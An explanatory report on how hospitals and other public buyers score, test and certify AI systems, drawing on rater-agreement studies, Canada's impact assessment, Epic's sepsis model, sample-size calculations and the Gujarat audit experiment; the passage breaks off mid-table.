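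The choice of criteria matters because people tend to look for the problems a form mentions. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 students worked in small teams on an imagined video chatbot, and each team completed a form from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US Chief Information Officers Council. Afterwards, five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, and all five had used the Microsoft form, which mentions it. Several students with the US form worried about children, and only that form had a question about them. A hospital whose rubric omits night staffing may therefore never discuss it, so nurses should help choose the criteria.

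### Evidence and scoring levels

The rubric should list the evidence the hospital will accept for each criterion. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, using accuracy as the example.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's word | A salesperson says the score catches 80% of deteriorations | The hospital has nothing to check |
| The provider's documents | A test report gives the number of patients, the alert threshold and the results by age | The provider chose the data and what to report |
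| An outside report | Another hospital publishes a study, or a certifier issues a certificate | The patients, software version or scope may differ |
| The buyer's own test | The hospital runs the score silently on its wards for three months | The test takes data and staff that a small hospital may lack |

Epic's sepsis model did much worse in outside studies than in Epic's own, which illustrates why a hospital should prefer the stronger kinds of evidence. However, the ranking of evidence can change with the question. A specialist laboratory will usually find more security holes than a hospital's own IT department, so the hospital might insist on its own test for accuracy but accept an outside report for security.

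If the provider supplies no acceptable evidence, the raters should give a score of 0 until it does. Otherwise a provider could score higher by withholding a bad test result than by disclosing it.

The scoring levels also need descriptions. If a rubric defines 2 as "fair" and 3 as "good", each rater has to guess where one ends and the other begins. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University with more useful wording, which distinguishes, for example, an untested procedure for restoring an earlier version of a model from one that staff have tested. A hospital could adapt this wording to a scale from 0 to 4.

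| Score | Can the hospital return to the earlier version after a bad update? |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is no way to do it, or no evidence of one |
| 1 | The provider says it can do it but has no written procedure |
| 2 | The provider has a written procedure that nobody has tested |
| 3 | The provider has tested the procedure and named the people responsible |
| 4 | The hospital has also tested the procedure successfully |

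### Weights, must-pass conditions and the decision

Each criterion has a weight that determines how much it counts. To calculate the total, the hospital divides each score by 4, multiplies it by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. If the pass mark is 70%, a product that is excellent in every other respect could pass even though nobody can undo an update.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
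|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hospital's patients | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| Manageable number of alerts | 25 | 4 | 25 |
| Similar accuracy across patient groups | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Data security | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Control over updates | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 90 |

The product gets 90% and passes. If the next update makes it miss half the deteriorating patients, the hospital will have to switch it off or wait for a fix. Criteria with higher weights have the same problem. A product that scored 0 for accuracy and 4 for everything else would get exactly 70% and also pass.

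Changing the weights or the pass mark is a poor remedy. The hospital would have to give updates a weight above 30, more than accuracy has now, for a score of 0 on that criterion to fail a product. Raising the pass mark to 91% would reject the product in the table, but it would also reject one that scored a solid 3 on every criterion.

The hospital could address this problem with must-pass conditions, such as requiring at least 3 for accuracy and at least 2 for updates, whatever the total. It should reserve these conditions for failures that no other strength could make up for, because a single mistaken rating on any one of them could eliminate a good product.

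The decision rule then determines what the hospital does with the scores. It might buy the cheapest product that scores at least 70% and meets every must-pass condition, and offer a trial for any product that falls short only because evidence is missing. The hospital should settle the rule before it opens the bids, since a manager who already has a favourite could otherwise adjust the weights until that product wins.

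### When two raters disagree

Suppose two raters score the same product, and one is a level stricter than the other on every criterion. If the more lenient rater gives all 3s, the product gets 75% and passes, while the stricter one gives all 2s, so it gets 50% and fails. The gap is 25 points whatever the weights are, because each level is worth a quarter of a criterion's weight and the weights add up to 100.

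Two assessors using the same rubric often differ by one level. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) tested a security rubric for AI software by comparing 30 scores by two assessors on a scale from 0 to 3. The assessors gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level 96.7% of the time, though two people choosing levels at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time. The assessors disagreed most where the only evidence was a written description, which is another reason to ask for test results.

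How a 60% agreement rate affects a purchase depends on the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the hospital's two raters differ by one level on 40% of criteria. If chance determines who scores higher each time, the differences partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the gap between their totals is 7.5 points, which is still enough to reverse many decisions near the pass mark. If one rater is always stricter, the differences don't cancel out, and the average gap is 10 points.

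Raters can agree more often when they only have to find out what a document contains. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports on AI evaluations. Of 390 pairs of independent scores, 85.4% matched exactly. The study also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.75 for reports that accompanied a model's release and 0.83 for later ones.

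Experts can score the same response differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's responses on mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts agreed least on whether the system kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. When one expert scored a response high on this, the others tended to score it low.

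*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) interprets this result as a sign that researchers have not defined precisely enough what they want to measure. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) offers some support for that view, although its raters were AI models. They agreed fairly well on risks they could recognise from particular wording, such as how a response expressed a dose (alpha 0.71), but poorly on risks that required clinical judgement, such as whether the response involved a high-alert medication (0.19).

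Better definitions probably would not have brought the mental health experts into agreement, because they disagreed about what an AI system should do for patients. A hospital may have the same problem. If a doctor thinks a missed deterioration is far worse than a false alarm and a nurse thinks the wards already have too many alarms, more detailed scoring levels won't settle their disagreement. Someone with authority has to decide how many false alarms the hospital will accept, and the raters can then apply that decision.

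At least two people should score each product separately and compare their scores before calculating totals. Where the scores differ, the raters can go back to the evidence. If their totals still fall on both sides of the pass mark, the hospital should get more evidence, because averaging the totals would hide the disagreement. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum alphas of 0.70 and 0.80 for AI evaluations but warns that meeting them could become a formality. Even perfect agreement between raters doesn't show that a criterion is relevant to patient safety.

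### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government has one of the most developed scoring instruments. Since 2019, departments that want to automate all or part of an administrative decision have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

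The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The mitigation score can reach 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
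| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

For example, a raw score of 90, or about 53%, puts a department at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or about 45%, and moves it to Level II. With 61 points, it would stay at Level III. One mitigation point for something like an extra consultation can therefore change the safeguards the department has to provide.

There is no pass mark, but a higher level means stricter requirements, such as more outside expert review or more human involvement in decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance claims gave a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put the system at Level I. At that level, the department did not need a peer review and did not have to give notice that it was using the system.

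Under the instructions, departments that do not know an answer choose the option with the lowest score. A department that does not know whether its system poses a particular risk therefore gets a lower risk score than one that knows it does. A buyer's rubric should instead assign the highest risk score when evidence is missing.

The assessment mainly covers how a system is used, and *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises it for paying little attention to the technical choices that could cause harm. Most answers are also short. In the published assessment of a system that sorts visa applications, only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long explanation, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026). Students in Johnson and Heidari's study struggled to understand how the tool turned their answers into points. One noticed that it gave credit for having a procedure without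 specifying what the procedure had to contain.

Some of these weaknesses matter less for systems that need peer review. According to a Government of Canada guide (2025), reviewers should examine the assessment and its supporting documents for technical soundness, among other things. Departments must also complete the questionnaire when they start designing the project and again before the system goes into use, and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

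They have to publish the final results, but few assessments were public in the first years. An article in The Conversation counted 18 in April 2024, five years after the requirement took effect. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 that August. Its *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half came from the immigration department and that the assessments varied in quality.

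These counts don't give a completion rate, because nobody has published the number of systems that needed an assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register of AI systems that the government released in November 2025, which listed 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. Many of these probably did not need an assessment, since 86% were for internal use and some were still early projects, so dividing 22 by 409 (about 5%) would not give a reliable rate. *SCITUS* (2026) reports that departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line with the rules, so some of the missing assessments may not have been due at the time of the counts. The immigration department's large share still suggests that other departments used the tool much less.

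### Instruments in the United States and the EU

Public buyers elsewhere use tools that don't produce a score. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that began in San José, California, publishes an AI FactSheet in which providers describe their product's purpose, training data, test results, known weaknesses and updates. This gives a city without data scientists a good list of questions, and answers from competing providers in the same format. But the answers are each provider's own account of its product, and the city has to decide what would be good enough.

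In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued buying rules for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22. It directs agencies to write contracts that protect government data and let them monitor a system's performance and change providers. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. These practices work like must-pass conditions. An agency that does not follow one of them must stop using the system, however well it does on the others, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

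Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some buyers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A public hospital with a hiring tool would have to describe how it will use the tool, how often and on whom. It would also have to identify the likely harms, explain who will oversee the tool and say what it will do if something goes wrong. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

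Article 27 of the EU AI Act sets no scoring levels or pass mark. The European Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template, including an automated tool. Under the 2026 amendments reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, buyers can also reuse relevant parts of their existing data protection assessments. This will save work, but a hospital could complete the questionnaire carefully and still not know whether its hiring tool ranks nurses well.

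Buyers of the same product may also repeat much of each other's work. After trying out a similar assessment of algorithms and fundamental rights, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended better coordination between public bodies, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm. These municipalities could share the analysis of the algorithm, and each could describe its own staff, residents and appeals process.

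| Instrument | Who completes it | How it reaches a result | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department using the system | Points determine one of four impact levels | Mainly the use |
| GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet | The provider | The buyer interprets the answers | The product |
| US federal rules for high-impact AI | The agency using the system | The agency must follow every minimum practice or get a waiver | The product and the use |
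| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | The buyer | The buyer describes risks and safeguards, without a score | The use |
| Carnegie Mellon prototype | An independent assessor | The lowest rating decides | The product and the use |

A hospital needs both kinds of judgement, because even an accurate early-warning score is a bad purchase if no nurse is free to respond to its alerts.

### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

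Kim and colleagues designed their prototype for independent assessors. The assessors interview the people who commissioned, built and use a system, as well as people affected by it, and collect documents, data and code. They then fill in a "maturity matrix", a rubric that covers 41 topics, from the original reason for the project to monitoring after launch. On each topic, they rate the team's process and its outcomes separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

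The matrix has no weights. A single "lagging" rating means the whole system fails to meet baseline industry expectations. The product that got 90% in the earlier example would fail because it has no way to turn off or roll back a harmful model, which counts as lagging.

This rule prevents strengths from offsetting a serious weakness, but it also means that one mistaken rating can fail a sound system. With two ratings on each of 41 topics, an assessor makes 82 judgements. If each had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly marked as "lagging", a sound system would have about an 81% chance of failing (1 − 0.98⁸²). Assessors who use the matrix should have a colleague check every "lagging" rating before they issue a report.

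The researchers tried the prototype on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The interviews showed that the company had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the idea was feasible. The project team had not consulted the intended users enough, and one designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for".

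Six experts in AI auditing and governance saw the prototype and generally thought that professionals could use it. Three expected some errors, partly because assessors might judge the same thing differently. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assessment.

These early tests provide more evidence about the interviews than about the ratings. Kim and colleagues did not collect data on the systems' outcomes, such as the models' performance, so they could not properly test half of the matrix. The company had already withdrawn its tool by then, and nobody tracked either system to see whether a better rating led to better results. They describe their evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies.

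The paper also says that qualified buyers could use the prototype, but a hospital would have to adapt it because hospitals usually cannot interview a provider's developers or inspect the code. Under the prototype's rules, if assessors lack the access to rate even one topic, the entire system gets the grade "inadequate access". That grade is a reasonable warning from an independent assessor, but a hospital comparing three products would probably have to give it to all three.

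The hospital could instead use the matrix's ten topics on deployment and monitoring, which include instructions for users, updates and the response to harm. It can judge most of these from the provider's documents, a demonstration and its own plans. It could make the response to harm a must-pass condition and include the other topics in its weighted score.

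## What buyers are able to test

A hospital's rubric can require testing an AI system on the hospital's own patients, but this takes records, skilled staff and access to the software. The best evidence of how many buyers run such tests comes from US hospitals. A federal health agency funds a survey of their computer systems, and in 2023 and 2024 the survey covered how hospitals evaluate predictive AI, meaning models that estimate a patient's risk or forecast events such as missed appointments.

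### How many hospitals evaluate their models

Two sets of figures from this survey seem to show fast progress in hospitals' evaluation of predictive models. For 2023, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. For 2024, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias.

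Much of that increase disappears when the same definition is used for both years. The 82% includes hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models. Chang and colleagues separately counted hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, and their 2023 figures on that measure nearly match Nong's. The news site MedTech Dive reports that 1,696 hospitals in Nong's study used models. The 2023 sample in the federal figures is the same size, so the two studies almost certainly drew on the same answers.

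| Hospitals with predictive AI that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of their models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most of their models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any of their models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most of their models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals doing any evaluation barely changed. More of them now evaluate most of their models, but many still do not. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also used the 2024 answers but included hospitals whose models run outside the patient record system. In that wider group, 47% checked most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after launch. A third did none of these things for most of their models.

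Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals with AI used it for about nine of the 16 tasks the survey listed, such as writing up consultations or suggesting billing codes. The study covers only adoption, and the 2024 evaluation rates date from before most hospitals had these tools. The American Hospital Association (2026) has added separate questions on evaluating generative AI to this year's questionnaire.

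### Small, rural and independent hospitals

Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024 show large differences between hospitals. The evaluation columns count hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Evaluated for accuracy | Evaluated for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
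| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |

Belonging to a hospital system makes a bigger difference than size. Small hospitals trail large ones by nine percentage points in testing for accuracy, while independent hospitals trail system members by 35. A small hospital in a system can use the system's analysts, while an independent one would have to hire its own. However, size, location and ownership overlap, and the figures do not separate their effects.

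Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that evaluated most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in hospital systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

Independent hospitals use fewer models, so they add less unchecked AI than these rates suggest. Multiplying the columns shows that in each group, roughly a fifth of all hospitals use predictive AI without reporting accuracy checks on most of it. But an independent hospital that buys a model is much less likely to find out whether it works there.

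### What "evaluated" means in a survey answer

Respondents to the survey report what share of their hospital's models somebody has evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". The survey's example of accuracy is sensitivity, and its example of bias is equal false-positive rates across racial groups. Respondents don't have to state what the test found or whether a bad result made anyone switch a model off. They also don't have to state how many patients the test included, so a hospital that looked at 50 records can give the same answer, "all models", as one that looked at 50,000.

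A hospital can also answer yes because another hospital in its system ran the test, which may partly explain why hospitals in systems answer yes more often. A test at one hospital might not be enough for another, because the Epic Deterioration Index was much less accurate at some campuses in the Yale system than at others.

The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, but 15% of hospitals still answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but this cannot fully correct the results if hospitals that take evaluation seriously were more likely to respond.

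Healthcare Innovation's smaller *Survey* gives some idea of what hospitals do in practice. Of the 25 health-system executives surveyed, 23 said their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before using them. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor, and others ran a limited pilot or compared the AI's output with their staff's work. Only 11 of the 25 organisations had a test environment, so at least 12 evaluated AI tools without one. UPMC, the hospital group behind the survey, has a reason to draw attention to this shortage because it promotes its own testing platform in *Validation and Trust* (2026).

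### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a provider reports that its early-warning score catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate. This percentage is the score's sensitivity, which is calculated only from patients who deteriorated. If a hospital's test includes n such patients and the true sensitivity is p, the measured sensitivity will vary by chance with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of tests, the result will be within 1.96 standard errors of p.

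To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, the hospital sets 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If 5% of patients deteriorate, the hospital needs 246 / 0.05 = 4,920 patients to include 246 who do. Unless it pooled cases with other hospitals, a hospital with 1,500 admissions a year would take more than three years to collect them, and the provider might have replaced the model by then.

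| What the hospital wants to know | Patients who deteriorated | All patients, if 5% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 246 | 4,920 |
| Sensitivity to within 2.5 points | 984 | 19,680 |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points for a group with a tenth of the cases | 2,460 | 49,200 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many patients. Bias is harder to test than overall accuracy because the hospital needs 246 cases from the smaller group alone, as the last row shows. Even then, if the hospital measures each group to within five points, it can estimate the gap between them only to within about seven.

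The same arithmetic applies to other buyers. If a school with 800 pupils buys software that flags those likely to drop out, and 5% (40 pupils) drop out each year, it will need about six years to reach 246 cases. A city that buys a tool for flagging suspicious benefit claims may have plenty of claims but not know which are fraudulent. To measure sensitivity, it would also have to investigate a random sample of the claims the tool did not flag.

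Hospitals also have to determine which patients deteriorated. If a nurse needed ten minutes per record, reviewing 4,920 records would take 820 hours. A computer can apply a fixed definition of deterioration much faster, but it will label some patients differently from a doctor who reads the notes.

Small buyers can still detect a very bad product. Suppose a hospital collects 30 patients who deteriorated, which takes about 600 admissions, and the score caught 18 or fewer of them. If the true sensitivity were 80%, the provider's figure, a result that poor would happen less than 1% of the time. The hospital would not know whether the sensitivity was 45% or 60%, but it could reject the provider's figure for its own wards.

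Most buyers can't check enough outputs to detect rare failures. If a hospital checks n outputs and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If a program that writes up consultations invents a drug allergy once in every 10,000 notes, a hospital that checks 1,000 notes has a 90% chance of finding no invented allergies. It would need to check about 30,000 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

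Purchasing staff with no data of their own can still calculate the margin of error in the provider's test results. US cities already request such results through the AI FactSheet. A buyer can also ask how many true cases the test included, how the provider defined a case, and which sites the data came from. If a sensitivity of 80% was measured on 40 true cases, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so a rival product with 75% may be just as good.

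### Epic's sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In a study published in 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, compared the model's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. According to a summary by the NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays.

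Patel and colleagues report that 12% of the study's alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Chance cannot explain the model's low sensitivity of 33%, because the study included more than 2,500 true cases and the margin of error was about two percentage points.

The study contradicted Epic's own figures partly because the two sides counted different patients as having sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful in care. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give a patient a high score because a doctor already suspected an infection, when an alert would be of little use.

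Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different kind of model that learns from each hospital's records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same systems.

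The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to Epic's current model. But Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so a hospital should check which version it has before relying on either study.

### What a local test can find

Wong and colleagues' results also show how much a hospital could miss by relying on the average. The threshold in the table is the score at which the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

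| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits in which the patient had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. A higher AUROC also did not guarantee more useful alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was much rarer among its patients than among Oregon's, so a smaller share of its flagged visits involved sepsis.

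The last row has more to do with hospital routine than with the model. During a patient's first hour, the model cannot make a reliable prediction without a blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. If those patients got no useful alert, Michigan's threshold caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there, not 60%. FDA clearance would not provide the number of a hospital's own sepsis patients who would fall into this gap, but any hospital can work it out from when their blood counts came back, without access to the model.

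A model's score also depends on the method of counting. At Emory, the AUROC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each visit once, but 0.76 when they counted every prediction the model made during the visit. Two hospitals with the same results could count differently, and both could truthfully tell the federal survey that they had evaluated the model for accuracy.

All four health systems adapted the model to their own records first, so the study does not show how well the model works as supplied. Small hospitals with too few records to adapt the model most need to test it locally, but they also have the fewest cases to test it on.

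### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Testing is harder when a system writes or plans, because there may be no single right answer. Many buyers of general-purpose models therefore look at published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many of these into one index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first in November 2026.

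Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied on the index, but not when Epoch gave them its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that Epoch graded by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met it. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer who had seen only the index might have picked the cheaper of the two.

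*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why such gaps arise. Benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to find the relevant context and use several tools.

The result does not show whether Claude Fable 5.2 would also write better discharge letters, so a hospital would need to test that itself. Few buyers could run a test like Epoch's, because Epoch's staff evaluate AI for a living and still found it more work than most standard benchmarks. A hospital could run a simpler test, such as having each model draft letters for 50 past patients and asking two doctors to grade them without knowing which model wrote which.

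Fifty letters would be barely enough to detect a gap as large as Epoch's. If the doctors passed 82% of one model's letters and 65% of the other's, the margin of error on the 17-point difference would also be about 17 points. Using the same patients for both models would usually narrow that margin, as would giving partial marks. If the models were only five points apart, the hospital probably could not tell which was better.

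### When the buyer cannot get access

Even a skilled buyer needs a way to run the system on its own data. Executives in the survey reported by Healthcare Innovation said this could be difficult when the AI was part of a vendor's larger platform. That arrangement is common in hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of those with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their patient record system.

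A hospital can test a closed model's accuracy if it can export the model's scores. Checking the provider's own evidence is harder. Wong and colleagues studied an Epic model that 731 hospitals were using. Their cited source for Epic's test results was a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees, so a purchasing officer at a small hospital could not have looked the results up.

A buyer can settle some of this in the contract by asking for a silent trial, the right to export every score with the model's version number, and permission to share its findings with other buyers. It should ask before signing, while the provider still wants the sale. A large hospital chain is more likely to get these terms than an independent hospital with 25 beds, which may have to accept the standard contract or go without the product.

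When a buyer tests a system also affects what it can test. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital buying its first early-warning score can run it silently before using it, so alerts can't bias the results by prompting doctors to order the tests that define a case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues could not rule out that bias in their own results.

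## How assessments are gamed

Even a test on many patients can produce a false pass if someone who benefits from a pass has influenced the assessor, the test cases or the decision whether to test. Few researchers have measured how often this happens with AI, because they would need a reliable second check of each verdict. Researchers had such a check for pollution audits in India.

### When the audited company pays

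Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as an AI provider chooses and pays a notified body. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state regulator.

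The old system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

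The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them kept the old system and 233, chosen at random, had a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
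- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the limit.

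The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the factories under the new one, so the drop did not come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system than at the comparison factories. A few extremely dirty comparison factories explain part of that gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The more accurate audits mainly reduced pollution at the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator seldom closed a factory or cut off its power for a small violation.

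Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of each. The accuracy bonus started a year later. At that point, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system, but not under the old one. This suggests that the bonus made the reports more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time.

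The evidence that the repeat checks helped by themselves is weaker. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been rechecked. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, because without checks an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

An AI scheme could copy most of the Gujarat scheme. A public body could assign a certifier to each hiring tool, pay it from a levy on providers and have a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test would be easier than in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes between visits and a stored version of a program does not. The results would be harder to judge, because the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, whereas Gujarat had numerical limits. The second laboratory could therefore show that the certifier had measured wrongly, but not that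 it had been too lenient.

The EU has adopted one part of the package for some biometric systems. The provider appears to lose its choice of certifier but still pays the certifier directly.

Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories time to clean up for the day. The repeat checks were unannounced, so factories could not prepare for them. TÜV Rheinland likewise arranged its visits to the breast-implant maker PIP in advance.

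The incentive to please a paying client mainly distorts third-party certification, because a hospital that tests a product with its own staff has no client to lose. But a consultant who runs the test for the hospital may notice that the manager paying the bill wants a particular answer, and is then in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the plants they audited.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

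A provider that can choose its certifier may be able to try another if the first refuses. Suppose each of k certifiers independently passes a bad hiring tool with probability p. The chance that all of them refuse it is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one certifier gives a false pass | One certifier | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
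| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

If each certifier mistakenly passes a bad tool one time in ten, a provider that applies to up to five of them with such a tool has a 41% chance of getting at least one certificate. The chance would be lower if the certifiers used the same test and made the same mistakes, because a tool that failed once would usually fail again.

A provider can raise its chance of getting a bad tool certified by choosing a lenient certifier. Suppose four certifiers each have a 2% chance of passing the tool and a fifth has a 42% chance. The average is 10%, but a provider that knows which certifier is lenient can get a 42% chance from a single application. Duflo and colleagues point out that this gives auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

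Shopping for a favorable assessment does much more damage to certification than to buyers' own assessments, because one certificate serves every buyer. If 1,000 hospitals each judged a bad tool separately and 10% got it wrong, about 100 would buy it. If they all relied on one certificate, and the provider could try five certifiers with the same error rate, there would be a 41% chance that all 1,000 were misled. A provider can also offer a poor product to hospitals until one accepts it, but each acceptance misleads only one hospital, unless the provider then uses that hospital as a reference.

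A public record of every certification attempt would help buyers interpret a certificate. Suppose half the tools on the market are bad, and each certifier passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Suppose also that providers keep applying until they pass or have tried five certifiers.

| What the buyer knows | Chance that the certified tool is bad |
|---|---|
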